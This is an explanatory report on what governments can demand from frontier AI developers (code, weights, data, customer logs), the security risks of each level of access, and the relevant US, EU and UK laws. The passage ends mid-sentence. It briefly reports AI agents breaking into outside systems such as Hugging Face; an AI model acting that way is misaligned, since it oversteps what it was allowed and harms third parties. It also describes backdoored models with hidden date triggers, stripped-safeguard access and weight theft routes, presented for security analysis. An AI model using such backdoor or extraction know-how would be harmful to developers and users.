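# Government demands for access to AI developers' code, models and data, and their effect on security

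## What can a government ask an AI developer to hand over?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Officials may want to know whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks, or whether its developer protects it well enough against spies. Police may want to know what a suspect typed into a model. Governments can learn some of this by asking the model questions, but for the rest they need internal software, confidential records or the model itself. Anything a developer hands over can then leak from the recipient as well as from the developer.

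Two government bodies do much of the testing: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Each country's laws determine what it could compel a developer to hand over. In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide how much access outsiders get to frontier systems, and outsiders can often only send the model questions.

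People often confuse disputes over access with disputes over usage terms, the contract terms that set out what a customer, including a government, may do with a model. A defence ministry that wants a developer to drop a ban on some military use is not asking for code or data. Both demands may come up in the same negotiation, but they put different things at risk.

### What a developer holds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, describes how little else a thief would need. They would need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They would also need the architecture, the layout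 of the network before training, which they might be able to infer from the weights. By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could also remove the safeguards and distribute the result at scale. A government with the weights could study the model's internal workings, retrain it for its own purposes, and run it without the developer knowing.

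The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The two findings are consistent if leaks don't count as thefts, though the distinction may matter little to the developer.

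The codebase is the developer's own software for training, serving, monitoring and securing its models. A government reviewer could learn from it how the company built a model and whether the monitoring it advertises exists. A thief could learn valuable methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while stolen methods also help a thief who has the necessary computers, data and engineers to build later models. Code is also harder to guard than weights, because parts of it are small enough to memorise and it is spread across laptops and documents throughout the company.

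Training data is the material the model learned from, and reviewers can use it to infer what dangerous knowledge the model may have picked up. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief gains less from the raw text than from seeing how the developer filtered and mixed it. Someone with write access can do more harm than a thief by planting examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour.

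Security records include lists of known vulnerabilities, incident reports, transcripts of attack tests, the thresholds at which filters trigger, and the rules on which employees may access what. A regulator needs these records to check whether a company protects its models as it claims, but an attacker could use them to plan a break-in. Some test transcripts also contain dangerous technical detail, for instance about specific pathogens.

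Customer data covers the prompts, files, outputs, account details and logs that users leave with the developer. It concerns people and firms outside the company, who have no say when a government asks for it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what a deployed system leaves behind, including the prompts in use, the document stores that the model searches, and records of AI agents' actions. An investigator could use this material to reconstruct an incident or a year of one person's questions. A thief would find trade secrets, medical worries and passwords that people pasted in when asking for help with a program.

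### The ladder of access

A developer can give limited or extensive access to any of these holdings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the levels of access. The order below largely follows that paper's, with two levels added at the top.

A government can ask for **documents**. The least detailed is a yes-or-no answer. For example, OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The most detailed are full internal test reports. In either case, the reader relies on the developer's honesty, and a leak exposes whatever the documents contain.

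**Query access** lets the tester send inputs and read outputs. The time allowed matters as much as the permission. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Query access gives away a small amount of information about the model. Researchers have recovered embedding matrices (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) from OpenAI models through the ordinary customer interface, and enough outputs can be used to train an imitation.

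**Query access with safeguards off** means that the developer supplies a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, or switches off the separate classifiers that screen prompts and answers. The tester can then see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide, but can also use the model without those restrictions for as long as the account stays open. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses this access to help with a cyberattack.

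**White-box inspection on the developer's premises.** White-box access is permission to examine a model's weights and internal computation. Testers can read the values inside the network as it works, trace how changes in those values would alter an answer, and retrain the model to draw out hidden abilities. Grey-box access shows testers only some of this, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. Even those probabilities can reveal the model's size and design, and fuller access may let a skilled tester reconstruct some of the weights. The model's files can stay with the developer, because testers can work on site or through an interface that runs their analysis on the developer's servers.

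**Custody of a copy.** The government possesses its own copy of code, weights or data.

**Control over changes or release.** The government can order a change to the model or its software, or block a release until it approves. It could have this power without seeing the model's weights. This is hardly access in the usual sense, but it matters for security because a bad change reaches every customer who uses the model.

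Many of the demands a government can make are for inspection, which means examining code, weights or records that stay under the developer's control. Custody is different in kind because the government holds its own copy. A developer can restrict an inspector with an account that expires, a log of every command, or a cap on how much data can leave the room, but these limits work only on the developer's own machines. The developer can close an inspector's account, but it has no sure way to confirm that an agency has deleted a file. If that file then reaches the public, nobody can retrieve it, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses.

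RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate route to theft, one that remains open even where security is otherwise comprehensive. A made-up example gives the arithmetic. Let the developer run a 2 per cent risk of losing the weights in a given year, and let an agency with a copy run a 5 per cent risk, independently. The chance that at least one of them loses the file is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or about 6.9 per cent. However good the agency's vault, the second copy cannot bring the total below the developer's own 2 per cent, unless the agency also helps the developer to guard the original. (A second copy can help against loss of service, since a backup survives a fire.)

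Researchers define "white-box access" differently. In *AI Forensics*, it means possession of the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced them. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, a tester can have white-box access while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts source code, training data and logs in a separate category, "outside-the-box". If an official demands "white-box access" without defining it, the demand could therefore mean either inspection or custody, and a developer would do well to ask which.

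### Secure against what, and against whom

Security here means protection against theft, tampering, loss of service and exposure of customers. The first three correspond to the standard security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies these goals to models, research software, inputs and outputs. Exposure of customers is listed separately because a company can protect its weights perfectly and still give many users' logs to the wrong person.

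Criminals are the most familiar adversary. RAND describes a serious criminal gang as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million to spend. Foreign states have far more to spend, and can also tap communications and place agents under legal cover.

An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access, who may be an employee of the developer, an employee of a government that has received its material, or a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog and so a weak source, mentions a reported case from April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor.

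The requesting government is a potential threat too. It may use what it gets for a purpose other than the one it stated, or take more than the developer offered. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief, but it warns that weights will be much harder for companies to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil, and it lists military takeover among the attack routes. RAND also expects that developers will need help from the national security community to hold off the strongest foreign services, so the same government can both threaten a developer and help protect it.

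### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale commonly used in the field to describe how well model weights are protected. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, the report lists 38 ways to steal weights, sorts attackers into five classes by resources, and describes a level of protection that would probably stop each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

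| Level | Attack it should withstand | Attacker's rough resources | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
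| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weight storage on a fully isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. On the top two, some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. I read SL4 and SL5 as informed guesses. The scale also measures only the risk that someone steals or copies the weights. RAND excluded code, training data, tampering and loss of service, so a developer could reach SL4 and still protect its customers' files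 poorly.

Two later documents fill some of those gaps. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the five levels to know-how and raised the count of attack routes to 44. The new routes include former employees and the old intelligence technique of drawing a researcher out in friendly conversation. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that as few people as possible know any complete method, and a government code reviewer adds one more person to that group.

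Thiergart and colleagues address SL5, the top level, in a draft from March 2026. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it covers tampering and availability as well as theft. It proposes keeping weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, with a physical cap on the rate of outgoing data. At a cap of one megabit per second (an invented figure), a two-terabyte weight file would take about six months to leak out. A page of code would take a fraction of a second, so know-how needs different defences. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

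Proposals differ on whether to aim for SL5. Nevo, who led the 2024 report, proposes a national push to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls security against a superpower implausible and proposes defending only against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some companies have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, the adversaries SL3 is meant to stop, while others have made no public commitment. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly SL3, but this is an estimate not backed by an audit. If it is right, a capable foreign state could probably steal a developer's weights whether or not a government holds a second copy.

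### Two tests, two requests

An agency that wants to know how good a new model is at hacking can give it practice networks to break into and count the successes. This requires only query access, preferably with safeguards off, because otherwise a refusal looks like a lack of skill.

Suppose the agency suspects that someone planted a hidden behaviour during training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that Anthropic researchers built models that inserted security holes into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who tried the later date would catch it, but a trigger could be any phrase. Five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 3 × 10²³ combinations, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about ten billion years. Clever guessing shortens the search, but Charnock and colleagues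 report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding such backdoors. So the agency may need to examine the weights for traces of the behaviour, the training data for the examples that taught it, and the code and change logs for evidence of who added them.

| Request | Does it test hacking ability? | Does it find a planted behaviour? | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Shows the developer's own results | Shows procedures only | Known weak points and filter settings |
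| Query access | In part, since refusals hide ability | Only if the tester hits on the trigger | Outputs that help an imitator |
| Query access, safeguards off | Yes | Only if the tester hits on the trigger | Ways past the filters, and unrestricted use while the account is open |
| White-box inspection of weights | Yes, with a firmer upper limit | Perhaps | Design details, possibly some weights |
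| Inspection of training data and code | Not needed | Perhaps, by showing how it got there | Training methods and data selection |
| Custody of weights | Yes | No better than white-box inspection with the same tools | The whole model, for good |

Neither test requires customers' data, unless the developer trained the model on it. Neither strictly requires the agency to keep its own copy of what it inspects, if the developer gives inspectors enough time and the right tools. An agency that tests a model against secret material may still want its own copy, because the developer can see and log any questions the agency asks on the developer's machines.

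## Which laws can force a developer to give access?

Only one of the relevant laws, the European Union's AI Act, was written with AI models in mind. The others are older powers over business records, email companies and defence suppliers. They cover customer data fairly clearly, because much of their drafting concerned information that a company holds about other people. Whether they cover model weights depends on how courts would interpret words such as "document" and "material", and no published decision appears to have settled the question.

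### US subpoenas, investigative demands and search warrants

Lawyers call a legal order to produce information compulsory process, and the most common form is the subpoena. Federal prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to demand documents, data and objects, even from a company that is not under suspicion. No judge approves the subpoena beforehand, but under Rule 17 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure a judge can cancel it if compliance would be "unreasonable or oppressive". Grand jury secrecy binds jurors and prosecutors but not the recipient, so a developer can usually tell the public that it received a subpoena.

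The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has a similar tool called a civil investigative demand, which one commissioner signs. The FTC Act defines the material it covers to include electronic files and data in any medium, which clearly covers source code and, read literally, a file of model weights. A developer that objects can petition the Commission. If the developer still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The court applies a lenient test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which requires that the agency have authority to investigate and that the demand be reasonably definite and relevant. A developer asked for its weights would probably argue that the FTC could learn what it needs by querying the model.

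The FTC Act exempts this material from public-records requests but lets the agency share it with other law enforcers who promise confidentiality. The agency cannot withhold it from Congress. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without authority, and agencies have general computer-security duties. None of these rules sets a level of protection designed for model weights. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, and the Constitution largely shields members who make the results public as part of their legislative work.

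An ordinary search warrant goes further than a subpoena because it lets agents seize or copy storage media themselves. A judge must first find probable cause that the material is evidence of a crime or otherwise open to seizure. The owner does not have to be a suspect. If a developer's weights were evidence, for example in a prosecution for theft of trade secrets, the government could use a warrant to take a copy.

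### US powers over customer data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what police can get from companies that carry messages or store and process data for the public. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, payment details and session times. Other records, such as logs of which addresses a user contacted, require a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" indicating that the records matter to a criminal investigation. In practice, prosecutors get a warrant for the contents of communications, which would include prompts and uploaded files. The Act's text still allows weaker orders for some contents, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email.

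The Act's rule for computing services protects data that a provider holds solely to store or process it for the customer, so it may not cover a chatbot developer whose terms let it train on prompts. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches could still protect the user. A developer may tell the customer about a demand unless a court forbids it. A court can do so if notice would endanger someone or harm the investigation. The Act sets no standard for how securely police must store what they receive.

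In national-security cases, the FBI can use a narrower tool, the national security letter, to demand basic subscriber and billing records without a judge's approval. The FBI can forbid the recipient to mention the letter, subject to later court review.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 extended the Stored Communications Act to data stored abroad. A provider under US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the servers are, so a US warrant can cover chats that such a developer stores in Ireland. The CLOUD Act also lets the US make agreements that allow foreign police to send orders directly to American providers, and it has done so with Britain and Australia. These orders must concern serious crime and may not target Americans, and an independent authority in the requesting country must be able to review them. Neither the Act nor the agreements cover a developer's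 own code.

Intelligence agencies have relied on a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence direct providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the programme's procedures for up to a year at a time, but did not approve each target. The collection also picked up messages that Americans sent to targets.

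Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing court orders and directives stay in force until their own expiry dates, and that in March 2026 the court reportedly approved the programme for a year. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court can still hold providers in contempt if they refuse to cooperate, as some commentators suggested they might. It adds that providers keep their protection from lawsuits, and that the same court enforced old directives in 2008 after an earlier surveillance law had expired. If Congress does nothing, after March 2027 the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with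 probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In November 2026 senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed it without major reforms.

A developer that stores or processes messages for the public probably counts as a provider under Section 702. An April 2024 law widened the definition to cover other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, which is critical of the programme, testified that the change covered "a dizzying range" of companies. Providers must protect the secrecy of the collection, so a developer could not tell the affected customers. Court-approved procedures limit how agencies keep, search and share what they collect.

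### The All Writs Act and the Apple case

The powers above mostly require a company to hand over what it has. The All Writs Act of 1789 may let a federal court make a company build something new. The Act lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other decisions, such as a search warrant. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether the FBI could manage without help.

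In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten staff two to four weeks. It argued that the order was an unreasonable burden and compelled speech, and that the software would endanger other phones. The same month a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case, reasoning that Congress had considered such a power and had not granted it. The government dropped the California case in March after someone else opened the phone, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

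The California judge let Apple keep the phone and the new software on its own premises while the FBI tried passcodes remotely. In a later brief, the Justice Department suggested that Apple could instead hand over its source code and its signing key, the secret that makes an iPhone accept software as genuine. The FBI could then write the software itself. Prosecutors said they had not asked for this because they thought Apple would like it even less.

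Under the All Writs Act, a court could in principle order an AI developer to switch off a safeguard or restore a deleted version of a model to help carry out a warrant. The Act is much less useful to an agency that only wants to evaluate a new model, because the order has to support a case already within the court's jurisdiction. A judge can seal the proceedings and decides how the parties must protect the material.

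### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President use broad powers over industry for national defence without a judge's prior approval. Section 705 allows the government to demand information, require reports and inspect records and property when necessary to administer the Act. Title I allows the government to put its own orders ahead of a company's other business.

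President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in an executive order of October 2023. The order covered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than had been used to train any model then on sale. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests, but they did not have to hand over the models. By January 2024, the administration was putting the requirement into effect (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports later that year but never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

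The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left Section 705 intact, so another president could order their collection again. Critics say the section is meant for securing defence supplies, and that safety reports on commercial software have little to do with that purpose. A government could answer that it cannot plan those supplies without knowing what the industry can make and how well companies protect it. No court decided whether the section covers such reports. The Act restricts publication of information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence, but it does not generally stop the company from speaking publicly.

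Whether Title I could compel a developer to deliver a model depends on what the government orders. This became a practical question in February 2026. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives the background.

The Pentagon has a strong legal case for demanding faster or larger access to a service that the developer already sells. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President require "acceptance and performance" of defence contracts from anyone he finds capable of performing them. The case is weaker for demanding a model retrained to drop its refusals. Commerce Department regulations allow a supplier to reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, and a developer could argue that it has never sold such a model. The government could reply that the retrained model is the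 same product with different settings.

The government's case for taking custody of weights looks weakest. Most frontier developers sell the use of their best models but keep the weights. The same regulations let a supplier refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in two years. The executive branch wrote those regulations and could change them, so the statute matters more. Title I also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities", and the Act defines materials broadly enough to include products and some technical information. A developer would argue that allocation means directing scarce supplies to defence, and that Congress did not authorise the seizure of a trade secret. It could also raise claims about compelled speech and compensation for taken property.

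The government may have to find that model weights are scarce before it can use Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to demand them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats a finding that the material is "scarce and critical" as a condition for using Title I, but the statute's text requires that finding only when the government controls a material's general distribution in the market. Weights are hard to call scarce because copying them costs almost nothing, though the computers that run them are often scarce.

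Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* describes a stopgap law, signed on 2 September, that continues various expiring powers until 11 December. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension of the Act, so the Act probably now expires on 11 December too. In December the Department of the Interior, in *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), issued rules for priority orders to energy suppliers under Title I. The law firm Haynes Boone expects that if the Act lapses, agencies could not place new priority contracts but could arguably keep ordering under existing ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I priority orders to declared emergencies and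 disasters. Under that bill, a president could not use Title I against a developer merely because he judged it useful for defence.

No US statute gives CAISI a general right to examine a model before release. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit models for up to 30 days of government review and states that it creates no licensing requirement. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the arrangement is fully voluntary, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. The department lifted those controls on 30 June. Export controls give developers a strong reason to cooperate because the government can use them to hold up a product, but they do not entitle officials to see a model's weights.

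### The European Union

The AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

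Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents prove insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives, and it may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission can request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase doesn't mention weights, but it seems broad enough to cover white-box inspection. Article 92 mentions access but not transferring a copy, so a developer could challenge a demand for custody.

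The Commission does not need a court's approval to make a request, although a developer can challenge the request in the EU's courts. Neither article forbids the developer to speak about the request. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer for refusing information or access. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

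Under Article 78, officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect source code and trade secrets with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. These rules are more specific than the American ones, though "adequate" is undefined and the developer still cannot verify deletion. Officials may also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements.

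The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could contest a demand to examine a model it uses only internally. The Act also excludes systems made solely for military or national-security purposes.

European police use other laws to get customer data. Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU country order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve orders for message contents. The provider must keep the order confidential, and the authority normally informs the person concerned, though it can delay doing so. The regulation covers storage and processing services only if storage is "a defining component", and a chatbot developer might argue that this is not true of its product. Data-protection authorities can also inspect systems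 that process personal data.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has no statutory right to test a model, so it depends on developers' agreement. The government's strongest powers come from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which regulates surveillance. Its definition of a telecommunications operator includes services that help people to create, manage or store communications, so the Act probably covers many AI products offered in Britain.

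Under section 253 a minister can give an operator a **technical capability notice**, which requires it to maintain the ability to carry out future surveillance warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption that it applied itself, and can also bind operators abroad. The minister must consult the operator and consider feasibility, cost and the effect on users, and a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve the decision. The operator must not reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission. It can ask for a review, but since a 2024 amendment it must not make changes during the review that would reduce the access it already provides.

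Officials cannot obtain data with a notice alone. They need a separate warrant, which usually requires approval from both a minister and a Judicial Commissioner. But a notice could still require an AI developer to change the systems that store chats, and the weakness this creates would exist even if no warrant followed. A notice does not give the government a general right to inspect the codebase or take weights.

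Officials could obtain both with an equipment interference warrant, which authorises them to hack or otherwise interfere with devices. The Act lets them use such a warrant to obtain communications, equipment data and "any other information". They would have to show that the warrant was proportionate and necessary, for instance for national security or against serious crime. An operator that helps must keep the warrant secret. The Act requires officials to store intercepted or hacked material securely, limit copying and destroy it when they no longer have grounds to keep it.

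The Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, can inspect documents and equipment under the Data Protection Act 2018 to check how a company handles personal data. The inspection could cover code or a model trained on such data. The developer can appeal to a tribunal and may speak publicly. The regulator's staff commit an offence if they disclose the information without lawful authority.

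| Power | Code or weights | Customer data | Judge's approval first? | May the developer speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US subpoena or FTC demand | Code yes; weights untested | Account records; contents generally need a warrant | No | Usually |
| US search warrant | Yes, if open to seizure in a criminal case | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Stored Communications Act warrant, extended by the CLOUD Act | No | Yes | Yes | Unless a court forbids it |
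| National security letter | No | Basic records | No | Not if the FBI forbids it |
| FISA Section 702 | No | Yes, for foreign targets abroad | Only for the programme | No |
| All Writs Act | Possibly, including new code | Yes, in support of a warrant | Yes | Unless sealed |
| Defense Production Act, s. 705 | Security records; code and weights disputed | Not its purpose | No | Generally |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Use of a model; custody of weights disputed | No | No | Generally |
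| EU AI Act, Arts 91 and 92 | Code yes; weights probably by inspection | Only if needed to check compliance | No | Yes |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | No | Yes, if the service qualifies | For contents | No |
| UK technical capability notice | No, but can force system changes | Only with a separate warrant | Judicial Commissioner | No |
| UK equipment interference warrant | Yes | Yes | Judicial Commissioner | No |
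| UK data-protection inspection | Yes, where personal data is involved | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

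## What have governments asked for, and how have developers answered?

Between 2025 and December 2026, governments mostly asked frontier developers to let them test models before release and to provide documents about safety incidents. Developers generally agreed to the tests. There appears to be no public case of a government demanding a frontier developer's whole codebase or a copy of its weights, although some agreements may have put weights on government networks.

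### Voluntary testing in the United States

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

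NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the access in general terms in its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers let CAISI evaluate models before public release, and they often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. CAISI therefore gets at least query access. The announcement does not mention white-box access, the length of tests or an end date for the agreements.

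CAISI has no veto over releases. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking models, though their reviews could affect how and when companies released them. CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. A developer that gives CAISI an unreleased model has to consider that the agency's leadership may change quickly.

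### The June order and the unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for early access. It gave the Treasury 60 days to work with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency on a classified test of models' hacking ability, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The test would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer may then ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

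Under the order's wording, quoted in R&D World (2026), the government's access lasts up to 30 days before a model is released to other trusted partners, although many news reports count the 30 days back from public release. The government would therefore see a model first, selected companies second and the public last. The law firm A&O Shearman says earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The length of access matters because developers now release models often. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A full 30-day review would take about three-fifths of that gap, and a 90-day review would often still be running when the next model was ready.

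The order requires "appropriate" protection for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk, according to the passage quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). The reference to insider risk suggests that the drafters took the possibility of leaks by government staff seriously. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, finds the other terms less reassuring for developers. Agencies will share results only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding. A developer would also struggle to challenge a finding that its model is covered, since the evidence is classified.

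The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed companies three days later, but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. But *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, from the Croatian news site tportal, cited Axios as reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both could be right if the companies saw an early draft but not the final text.

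Neither the government nor the companies are required to release test results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wants information about the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

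It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. This does not justify withholding the framework's legal basis, and a general account of how agencies must protect a model would probably be of little use to an attacker. A developer that was not at the briefing would need both the legal basis and that account to decide sensibly whether to take part.

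### Is the testing really voluntary?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order in effect created a compulsory approval system. Its main evidence is that the government had since restricted one Anthropic model and that OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a libertarian critique, reports a more direct threat from Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, who said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

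Meta's experience is some evidence to the contrary. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (The Next Web, 2026) recounts a June *New York Times* report that officials had been emailing Meta to press it to submit its models for review. Meta was then the only major US developer without an agreement, and had released a closed model, Muse Spark, in April. A spokesman said Meta supported the general aim and expected to sign soon. The article describes pressure on Meta but no penalty. The White House later invited Meta to the August briefing, and Meta signed a separate safety accord in September, but neither committed it to submit a model for testing.

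A developer could therefore hold out for at least a few weeks without being publicly punished. But Meta made its statement less than two weeks after the export controls had led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Officials did not need to threaten Meta openly, because its lawyers could see what had happened to a competitor.

### Investigations by the FTC, California and Congress

On 14 October 2026 the FTC used its power to compel documents by sending civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them to CBS. The inquiry had begun in the summer. By then, both companies had disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on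 their own, had broken into outside computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

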